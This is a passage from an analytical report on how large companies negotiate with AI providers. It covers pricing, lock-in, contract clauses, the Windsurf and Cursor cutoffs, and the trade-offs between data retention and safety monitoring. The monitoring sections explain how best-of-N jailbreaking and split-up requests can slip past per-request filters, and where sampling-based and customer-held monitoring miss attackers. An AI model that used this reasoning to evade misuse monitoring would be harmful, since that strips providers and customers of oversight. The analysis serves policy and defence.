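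IBTimes UK's *AI Price War Explodes As Companies Are Dumping OpenAI, Anthropic* likewise reports that customers are bargaining for volume discounts and the freedom to use several models. It names no customer and gives no contract figures, so it only weakly supports its headline. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests resistance at renewal had not yet reduced its total sales.

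A company can refuse a bigger commitment even while its use of AI is growing. Suppose it expects to use $10 million of one provider's models next year at list prices, and the provider offers 20% off for committing to the whole amount, which would bring the bill to $8 million. If the company instead moved half the work to a model that costs a tenth as much, it would pay $5.5 million without any discount. The provider would have to offer 45% off to match that.

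The company would do better still by committing only to the $5 million of work that needs the expensive model. With the same 20% discount, it would pay $4.5 million in all. If its use of AI then doubled, it could later raise its commitment to $10 million without wasting any of it. A customer that turns down a large commitment may therefore be waiting to find out which work needs the best model.

Rising bills, driven partly by AI agents, have made this kind of calculation more common. In one survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 93% of respondents said they had exceeded their AI budgets. In its broader 2026 survey, a fifth said their organisations had limited the use of AI because of running costs.

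Amazon's Alexa+ is the clearest named case of a company cutting its use of a frontier model. Business Insider reported from internal documents that the voice assistant's cloud costs were heading for about $1.7 billion in 2026, nearly three times the previous year's and about 60% above Amazon's target per monthly user. (That is the whole cloud bill, and the share spent on Claude is unknown.)

Amazon responded by sending more requests to its own models, reusing stored answers and handling simple commands with ordinary software. It also planned to move some specialised functions off Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. It expected these changes to let each unit of computing handle more than four times as many customer requests.

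Amazon owns part of Anthropic and earns fees from selling Claude, but its Alexa business had the same reason to save money as any other customer. Amazon is not a typical customer, though, because it has its own models and cloud. A retailer or bank would have to buy a cheaper model from someone else.

Software known as a router makes this easier by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Amazon says the router in its Bedrock service can cut costs by up to 30%, but it chooses only among models from the same family, such as a small Claude and a large one. That lowers the customer's bill but doesn't give it another provider to threaten to move to. For that, the company needs a router that works across providers.

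### Open-weight models as an outside option

An open-weight model is often the cheapest alternative, because no single seller controls the price. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index put the best closed model only 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight model in March, although models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely on a particular company's work.

An open-weight model can lower a company's bill even if the company never uses it, as the rival model did in the first section's bargaining example. But this works only if the provider believes the company could move the work. If computing capacity is scarce, the provider might even be pleased to lose the routine work, because it could sell the capacity to customers who pay more.

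Size helps a company more here than it did with Anthropic's offer to Apple, because running an open-weight model privately involves fixed costs for servers and specialist staff. If these come to $3 million a year, a company replacing $2 million of purchases would lose money, while one replacing $20 million could save millions. But a smaller company can avoid most of the fixed costs by renting the same model from a cloud provider, which limits the advantage of size.

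Some of the large companies that avoid Chinese open-weight models worry about censorship, hidden weaknesses or future legal restrictions. Running a model privately keeps the company's data from the model's developer but doesn't fix flaws in the model. A company that has ruled out these models can't threaten to switch to them, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### What makes switching hard

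Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that switching models is easy but switching the products built around them is not. At least three companies offer models of similar quality, the companies' costs are similar, and routing tools remove most of the work of connecting to a different model. In the simplest economic model of price competition, sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. Narayanan and Kapur think selling access to models meets the conditions for this unusually well.

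A comparison of AI with six capital-intensive industries, including railways, telecoms and airlines, found that in most of them the builders ended up with thin profits, while the businesses that used the infrastructure gained most of the value. Cloud computing was an exception, partly because its customers signed spending commitments and faced fees for moving their data out. Business software has also kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because its customers find it hard to leave.

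Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI developers to sell finished products, which they can make hard for customers to leave. A company that uses such a product for a year accumulates saved conversations, document indexes, custom instructions and tests that may not work elsewhere. Its staff get used to one system and may lose some skill at working without it. The developer can also offer prepaid credits or multi-year terms that make it costly to leave early. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that the company already pays for, which makes the AI seem free.

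They think lock-in is strongest when AI is sold as a "digital worker" that takes part in every team's work, and give Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as an early example. Such a system could come to hold much of a company's unwritten knowledge, and would then be very hard to replace.

This is a forecast, and some of the evidence so far points the other way. Anthropic's margins rose sharply in the first half of 2026, when it still earned a large part of its revenue by selling access to models directly. Narayanan and Kapur would answer that scarce computing is holding prices up for now. They may be right, but this can't be tested until computing is plentiful. They also concede that attempts to build marketplaces around chatbots have created little lock-in, and that open standards could let customers keep control of the software that directs their agents.

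They may also underestimate the work of changing models. A router can redirect a request in seconds, and replacing the model behind a chatbot that drafts marketing copy may take an afternoon. But a bank that uses a model to check loan documents must test the replacement, rewrite instructions tuned to the old model and get approval from its risk staff.

Lock-in matters most at renewal. In the first section's example, a buyer that could turn to a good rival model paid 55. If a year of building around the provider's product makes switching cost 20, the rival is worth only 10 to the buyer instead of 30, and the renewal price rises to 65. The buyer would also lose more if the provider cut it off. It can protect itself by negotiating a price cap or the right to export its data before it signs the first contract, when it can still easily choose another provider.

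Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced purchasing departments to ask for such rights. These rights can stop a provider from holding on to files, but they can't easily restore skills employees have lost. Apple has avoided much of this problem with Siri by building its own user interface and software for handling personal information, which few other customers could afford to do.

### What the contracts contain

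Private contracts are mostly secret, so the public evidence consists of providers' standard terms, news reports and advice from lawyers. Standard terms show the least a customer can expect, and lawyers' advice shows what a careful customer might ask for, but neither shows what the largest customers got.

The National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026), for example, treats the provider's use of customer data as the most important issue and recommends a default ban on training models with it. It also recommends treating usage records, such as when staff send requests and how often, as confidential, because they can reveal what a company is working on. Its other recommendation is that the customer should be able to end the contract if the law comes to classify an AI system as high-risk.

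| Usual clause | Whom it mainly protects | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for volume or committed spend | The customer | Widely reported, but hardly any figures |
| No training on customer data | The customer and people whose data it holds | Strong, because providers publish it in standard business terms |
| Copyright indemnity | The customer, and indirectly authors | Good for standard terms, poor for negotiated limits |
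| Uptime guarantee | The customer | Good for cloud services, poor for negotiated levels |
| Notice of model changes | The customer | Published minimum periods, few negotiated ones |
| Right to audit data handling and security | The customer and people whose data it holds | Little beyond standard security reports |
| Bias tests, content filters, documented limits | The customer, and others if the provider changes the model for everyone | Lawyers recommend them, but signed examples are scarce |

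Copyright indemnity means that the provider pays if someone sues the customer over the model's output. Microsoft began promising this to business customers in 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic soon made similar promises. The customers wanted protection from lawsuits, but the clause also benefits authors by giving the provider a reason to stop its models from copying protected work. It has this effect because authors can sue, whereas victims of a cyberattack planned with the model's help would find it much harder to sue the provider's customers. Those customers therefore have little reason to ask for a similar clause about attacks.

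Notice of model changes is mostly about reliability. Anthropic, for example, publicly promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and a large customer might negotiate a longer period. A long notice period could make AI slightly less safe for others if the provider has to keep selling an old model that is easier to misuse than its replacement.

Clauses on safety and quality are the most likely to help outsiders. The National Law Review recommends commitments on accuracy, bias testing, content filters and human oversight, with measurable standards where possible. Many of these commitments would apply only to the customer's own use. For example, a filter on a bank's chatbot protects only the bank's customers. But if the bank's tests exposed a flaw and the provider retrained the model to remove it, all the provider's customers would benefit.

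A contract term can therefore make a model safer for everyone if it changes how the provider trains, tests or releases the model, but few of the usual clauses do this. An ordinary right to audit covers the provider's security and its handling of the customer's data, which is much narrower than a frontier audit of what the model can do. Data retention rules also mainly protect the customer.

Apple likewise used its buying power to protect its own users' data, by having Google build a system that outside researchers can inspect. Neither company has published any condition on how Google must test Gemini for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Apple tests its own models, and hires native speakers to try to make them misbehave in many languages. This makes Siri safer but doesn't affect the Gemini that Google sells to others.

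## When providers refuse or ration sales

Although Apple could turn down Anthropic's price, providers sometimes refuse to sell. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each moved to cut off a coding tool because of who was acquiring it. Both have also limited some of their most powerful technology to customers they chose.

### Windsurf

Windsurf sells a code editor that lets users choose among several companies' AI models, and many users preferred Claude. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, it gave direct access to Cursor, a rival editor, but not to Windsurf. In early June it withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling Windsurf for older Claude models. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had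 wanted to pay for the full capacity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that week that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. The shortage also meant that Anthropic lost little revenue by refusing, because it could sell the same computing power to other customers.

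Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. It also stopped offering Claude on its free plan. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not completely cut Windsurf off from Claude, partly because Anthropic sells through resellers.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues and licensed Windsurf's technology. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company and announced that Windsurf now had full access to the latest Claude models.

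### Cursor

Cursor was a bigger customer. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX, then worth $2.64 trillion, wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it was doing so because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI also argued that the abilities of its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra,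 made the company more accountable for how customers used its technology.

The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Since the right to cancel would otherwise have lapsed, giving notice made sense even if OpenAI hoped to negotiate new terms.

Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who now works for SpaceX, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

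OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux objected that traffic does not indicate revenue. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026) summarises a WIRED report that OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $1 billion a year by the spring, and that Cursor was one of its five biggest customers at the start of 2026. Both sides could be right if OpenAI's models cost much more than the others on Cursor, or if Cursor had moved work away from them since the spring.

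Cursor had plenty of alternatives to OpenAI's models. It had already released Grok 4.5 in July, having built the model with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Engadget reported that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that Cursor's users could also reach OpenAI's models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, although this would not work for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor. OpenAI would have kept some of the business either way, and users with their own accounts would have paid standard prices.

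OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's French report *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that gave Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on how customers use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor's users kept the models they already had, but apparently waited three months for Astra.

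In a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams but did not explain what that progress was. Clubic relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its public share offering, and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular choice in a product that had cost it $60 billion and perhaps to rent computing power to OpenAI. The mention of outputs suggests that the new protections are at least partly about distillation. A rule against distillation would protect OpenAI's lead over Grok, whether or not it also improved safety.

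Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply when OpenAI might have bought it, but offered Cursor more when SpaceX owned it. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, and refusing to sell to a supplier it depends on would be risky.

### How a provider can favour its own product

Vertical foreclosure occurs when a company that controls something its rivals need uses that control against them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this for AI. One provider sells access to its model and also runs its own app, which competes with other companies' apps built on the same model. The provider sets the price of access and the quality of service each app gets. Rivals then decide whether to build on the model, and users choose among the apps.

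Quality here includes speed, reliability, available features, and how much text the model accepts at once. A provider can therefore harm a rival without raising prices, for example by giving its own coding tool faster responses or letting it process more text at once. Rivals find this hard to prove because a busy server can also cause slow responses.

The provider improves its own service until the extra profit no longer covers the extra cost. It applies the same test to its rivals' service, where an improvement attracts more paying developers but also helps rivals take users from its own app. Subtracting one result from the other gives the gap between the service the provider gives itself and the service it gives rivals:

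gap = [α·m·s·(1 − s + r) − p·ρ·η/q] ÷ γ

The first part measures what the provider gains by favouring itself. In it, α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the provider's profit per user of its own app, s is that app's market share, and r is the share of each rival. The second part is the revenue the provider loses, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival builds on the model, q is the quality of the rival's service, and η is how strongly ρ responds to q. The cost of providing quality is γ.

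A higher η makes the gap smaller. Besanson defines η broadly to include rivals that shut down, move to another provider, or send only part of their work elsewhere. If rivals can leave easily, the provider loses more revenue by treating them badly.

Suppose a provider makes a profit of 50 a year from selling to a coding tool, and would make 200 from the tool's users if they all moved to its own product. Now suppose it slows its service to the tool. If the tool has no other supplier, perhaps a fifth of its users move to the provider's product and its purchases fall by a fifth, so the provider gains 40 and loses 10. If the tool can switch, it moves most of its work to another model and few users notice any difference, so the provider loses most of the 50 and gains little.

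| Situation | Profit gained from users | Profit lost on access | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool depends on the provider | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Tool can switch easily | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Tool can switch, but others will buy the freed capacity | 10 | 0 | +10 |

In this example, easy switching weakens the motive in two ways, because the provider loses more revenue and wins fewer users. Besanson's formula includes only the first effect, because it has one provider and a rival that leaves cannot restore its quality elsewhere. The formula therefore probably understates how much switching protects customers. The third row shows why a shortage of computing can make harmful treatment profitable again.

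In Besanson's two-period version, the provider first treats everyone equally so that developers build on its model. Once they would have to pay to switch, it lowers their service to just above the level at which they would leave. This resembles the lock-in that makes ordinary customers pay more at renewal, except that the provider also gains by weakening a competitor.

His estimates for actual companies are much less useful. He puts the gap at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale of 0 to 1, and describes these figures as illustrative. Both are higher than his formula allows. With the values he gives for Google, including 20 rivals, the first part of the formula can't exceed about 0.08, and the second part only reduces it. The directions of the effects in the formula are plausible without these numbers.

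No one had systematically measured such gaps in public data by April 2026. Developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse shortly before Anthropic released its successor, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that limited capacity or changes in users' requests could look the same. He suggests that auditors send identical requests through a provider's own product and through its paid access, at the same time of day, for several months. A large customer could run much of that test itself and would have good reason to.

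### Does this explain Windsurf and Cursor?

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding tools that compete with their customers, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets OpenAI's decision about Cursor as a use of model access to strengthen Codex. Windsurf relied heavily on Claude when computing capacity was scarce, so Anthropic could refuse it and lose little. Cursor could switch much more easily and paid OpenAI far more. Its $1 billion a year would have been about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in February 2026, which Besanson puts at $25 billion. By his reasoning, OpenAI had a weak motive to harm Cursor, and it kept selling.

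But both providers had been competing with these tools for months, and they acted when the owner changed or seemed about to. Anthropic resumed supplying Windsurf once Cognition owned it, although Cognition's Devin also competes with Claude Code. Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it had mainly wanted to weaken a rival coding tool.

Besanson's formula also can't produce a complete refusal. With the values he uses, a provider always earns more by giving rivals a little service than none. OpenAI planned to end Cursor's contract altogether, which suggests a concern that his analysis leaves out.

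The new owners made AI models themselves, which probably matters most. Such an owner could use the tool to collect a competitor's outputs and train its own model on them. It would also probably move the tool's users to its own models over time, so the provider could expect less revenue from the customer even if it kept selling. Refusing would therefore cost the provider less, which fits Besanson's reasoning.

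OpenAI's distrust of Musk could also be sincere, given the violation he admitted. Letting users connect their own accounts would still have left some risk, because the model's answers would have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned.

### Models that only chosen customers can buy

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic decided not to sell it generally. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic chose them to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, and paid for much of their early use with credits.

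Large companies had to agree to use the model for defensive security work. Their size helped them get access, because large companies tend to make the software that other organisations depend on. But a bank or hospital outside the programme could not get access by offering more money.

Besanson treats such programmes as another way to harm rivals. The provider's advantage grows with the gap in ability between the restricted model and the one on general sale, and with the share of customers it excludes. He argues that the advantage lasts until the provider releases the better model. That is true only if nobody else builds one as good, and OpenAI announced in September that Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

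He accepts that a restriction can benefit society if the model is dangerous. To tell a genuine safety measure from an unfair restriction, he would require the provider to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state what must happen before a wider release. He judges that Anthropic met these conditions in April, partly because it admitted its competitors Google and Microsoft. But both companies also invest in Anthropic and resell Claude. OpenAI, which does neither, was not among the launch partners. The few dozen organisations admitted also seem unlikely to include everyone with a legitimate need.

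OpenAI released Astra widely, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. SpaceX therefore presumably got the public version in December, and despite its size it faced more conditions than an ordinary customer. OpenAI had said in August that it typically uses custom contracts with partners that large, partly so that their products are safe at scale.

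In the audit example in the first section, neither party had a reason to consider harm to outsiders. Here the provider has some reason to, because an attack carried out with its model could damage its reputation or lead to new laws. It can insist on conditions while no other company offers the same abilities. Once several companies sell comparable models, a customer that dislikes one provider's safety rules can look for a provider with looser ones. The ability to switch protects customers on price, but it would also make those rules harder to keep.

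## Data retention and safety monitoring

Providers struggle to maintain safety rules when customers can go elsewhere, as Anthropic found in 2026. In June it began storing prompts and answers from business customers using its strongest Claude models for 30 days to look for misuse. Some of these customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which a provider stores neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Within three months, Anthropic had agreed to let eligible customers hold the records themselves.

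### Why companies want nothing stored

Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as storing no prompts or answers "at rest" (roughly, on disk) after returning the answer to the customer. Customers have to request it, and it has exceptions. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse because American law requires it to report them.

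OpenAI and Anthropic already promise business customers not to train on their data, but that is separate from a promise not to store it. Stored data can still leak, and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. According to the article, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never held their data.

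A company that lets another firm hold its data also has to notify its own clients and update contracts, as customers told Anthropic while the two sides worked on a new system. Some rules limit who may read a document, so a law firm might break its duty to a client if an Anthropic reviewer opened a flagged conversation, even for a good reason.

### What a provider can detect without records

A provider with no stored data can still check each request as it arrives. For example, automatic filters called classifiers can block a request for help with a weapon, and the provider can record the block without recording the text.

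Checking requests one at a time can fail against a persistent attacker. If a filter misses a forbidden request once in 200 tries, someone who sends 300 slightly different versions has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic cites this attack, called best-of-N jailbreaking, as a reason to keep records of requests. But it is probably one of the easier kinds of misuse to catch without those records, because the provider can count how often it blocks each account.

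An attack split into harmless-looking parts is harder to catch. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes OpenAI's example of requests that look like ordinary research until someone reads them together. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as honest researchers to ask a certain kind of question, one such question raises the chance that an account is malicious to only about 1 in 5,000. Ten such questions raise it to about 9%, if each is independent evidence.

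To work this out, the provider must keep some record of all ten questions. It could keep a running score for each account instead of the text, but a score only covers patterns the provider already knows. If it learns in October about a method that attackers used in September, it needs the September text to find who else used it. At 9%, more than nine out of ten flagged accounts would be innocent, so someone has to read what they asked.

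Zero data retention could also protect someone who breaks into a business customer's account, because the intruder would get the same privacy that the customer negotiated. Anthropic says that some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that in September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

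### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced its rule on 9 June with two models, Claude Mythos 5, which it sold only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, which it put on general sale. Fable is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, mainly on cybersecurity and biology. The rule applies to these and later models of similar ability, which Anthropic lists in *Covered Models*. Customers who wouldn't accept the rule could keep using older Claude models on their existing terms.

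According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after automated systems flag it, and a log they can't change records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

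Customers could not avoid the rule by buying Claude through a cloud platform. In June, Amazon told its Bedrock customers that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary, according to an announcement quoted on Hacker Neus, a copy of a technology forum. Anthropic now says that data retained through Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud, so it may have softened this part of the rule early.

Some customers refused to accept the rule. Microsoft, which resells Claude, told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, according to *Zero, with an asterisk*, an unsigned web article. That is a weak source, but CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also mentions Microsoft as a company that reacted to the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would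 have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...". It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

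OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across requests. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two policies.

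When a bank's software sends a request to an OpenAI model, for example, OpenAI's existing filters check that exchange in isolation. If a filter refers it for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the bank's own cloud storage, where the bank must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is but no copy. These details come from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consulting firm Convective.

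Automated systems then examine related exchanges together. If they find a worrying pattern, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, but none of the text, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

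If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose what evidence to share. An appeal may therefore mean giving up some confidentiality. For example, if employees triggered the alert while testing the bank's own defences, the easiest way to prove this would be to show OpenAI the conversation, which the bank may not be free to do.

The system can only connect exchanges that it has kept. Suppose an attacker sends ten requests that all pass the filters, and the sampling rule keeps one in ten exchanges, a hypothetical rate. The system would then have only a 26% chance of keeping two or more of the attacker's requests to compare. A higher rate would catch more attacks, but the bank would have more sensitive records to protect.

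### Has anyone checked it?

OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper in September. It began the rollout on 22 September and published the implementation guide, but may not have published the paper. Neither Convective's article at the end of that month nor two late-November reports on OpenAI's privacy products mention it.

No outside check seems to have appeared either. The DeepLearning.AI article noted in early September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to decide what is unsafe. It also pointed out that software must decrypt text to scan it, so a company's systems may be able to read text that its employees can't see. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the design is perfectly feasible and that the hard part is verifying it.

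OpenAI is testing a feature that might help, Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from OpenAI itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the small trial on 25 November. OpenAI had not yet set a price, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) compares the feature to Apple's approach for Siri.

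Apple requires each server to prove that it runs approved software. The same kind of proof could show a customer which program scans its records. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such tools can improve both safety and privacy. These tools could show that the scanner sends out only an alert, but not whether it catches attackers.

### Anthropic hands over the records

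Anthropic announced its own system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software scans the records. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud company bills for storage.

More than 100 customers helped develop the system. Anthropic also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large American banks. According to Anthropic's statement accompanying the announcement, eight of the center's members helped define who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. They were not buying jointly, but this is closer to private buyers organising against a provider than any of the earlier cases. The account comes from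 Anthropic and quotes satisfied customers.

The public beta opened on 23 November. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service would run Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. When the software finds a problem, it creates a "Safety Case" listing the type of harm and the conversations involved, but not their text. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic gets an alert but can't open the conversations.

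Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records are in a protected format that even the customer's staff can't read directly. The security team presumably matches each alert to the company's own logs instead, so a customer with poor logs may struggle to investigate.

Google's conditions depend more on which features a customer uses. Business Standard reported in August that Google may log prompts to monitor abuse in some circumstances. Its search feature can store some queries for up to three days, and its maps feature can store prompts and answers for 30 days. Google also holds some data in memory for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. Customers therefore have to check their settings before assuming that Google keeps no data.

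| Arrangement | Who holds prompts and answers | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard rule for its strongest models | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for 30 days | Flagged conversations, through a logged process |
| Anthropic, temporary exception | Nobody | No stored text |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | An alert without the text |
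| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer, for 30 days, if a filter or sampling rule selects the exchange | The alert's category and severity |
| Google | Depends on the feature and settings | Google may log prompts in some circumstances |

### Companies that restricted use

Some companies had begun to limit which advanced models their employees could use and for which tasks, and to demand assurances about how providers handle their data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, published on 14 September, relays a report by The Information on these measures. Palantir is a data-analysis company with many government customers.

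Tom's Hardware traces the issue to Anthropic's June rule, but some companies also feared that providers would train models on their intellectual property despite having promised not to. OpenAI and Anthropic collect metadata about how business customers use their products, and Tom's Hardware found little information on what it contains. Zero data retention covers prompts and answers, so it may not resolve that concern.

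It is unclear whether Nvidia or Palantir got any provider to change its terms. Anthropic had announced its new system two weeks before the report, although the two companies' restrictions may be older. Complaints from banks and other regulated companies are better documented, and Anthropic cites them as a reason for the change.

### What the customers' pressure changed

Customers got Anthropic to remove some monitoring temporarily. From September, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention in their own internal applications until the new system was ready. In November it extended this to a new model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's filters still checked every request, but it had said in June that such checks were not enough for models this capable. It can withdraw the exception, for instance if a customer misuses it.

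The new system restores the records and the scanning, but the customer now decides what happens to a flagged conversation. That may work better than Anthropic's own review when someone has stolen the customer's credentials or an employee is misusing the model, because the customer knows what its staff are supposed to be doing and has strong reason to stop a thief.

Customer-controlled storage probably works worse when the customer itself is the suspect, because Anthropic then has to rely on that customer's report. Anthropic can still suspend the account, but with less evidence. An attack that runs through several customers would also be harder to piece together, since each customer's text is stored separately under its own keys. Anthropic has also promised not to train its filters on these records, so it will learn less from the attacks it catches.

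These losses may be small if the eligible customers are mostly large, established companies, which seem unlikely to plan attacks. A start-up that can't get the new terms stays under the standard rule, so Anthropic keeps the strongest monitoring on customers it knows less about. But a large company's account is also worth stealing, and Anthropic now depends on that company to respond to the alert.

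Competition probably mattered as much as the customers' size. Customers could move to OpenAI without giving up zero data retention, and Anthropic had feared they would. Bloomberg reported a day after OpenAI's announcement that Anthropic was already working on its own system, so the announcement did not start the change.

In the first section's bargaining example, a promise to delete data suited the buyer and the provider but harmed outsiders. The actual agreement was better for outsiders because Anthropic insisted on keeping some monitoring and had customers who themselves wanted protection from attacks. The customers used their influence to decide who holds the data and who may read it. They have a strong reason to ask for proof that the scanner doesn't leak their secrets, but less reason to pay for a test of how many attackers it misses.

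## The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department objected to Anthropic's usage policy, which did not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Unlike the banks, it had no need to bargain over stored prompts, because Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude. When Anthropic refused to remove the two limits, the Pentagon did much more than take its business elsewhere.

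### Two prohibited uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

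Anthropic gave the military looser rules than it gave its ordinary customers. The military's rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block requests and Anthropic could not see the scores.

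In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi (2026) described a stronger system, with filters that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. He relied partly on private sources. Lin's account is more reliable because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut.

### "Any lawful use"

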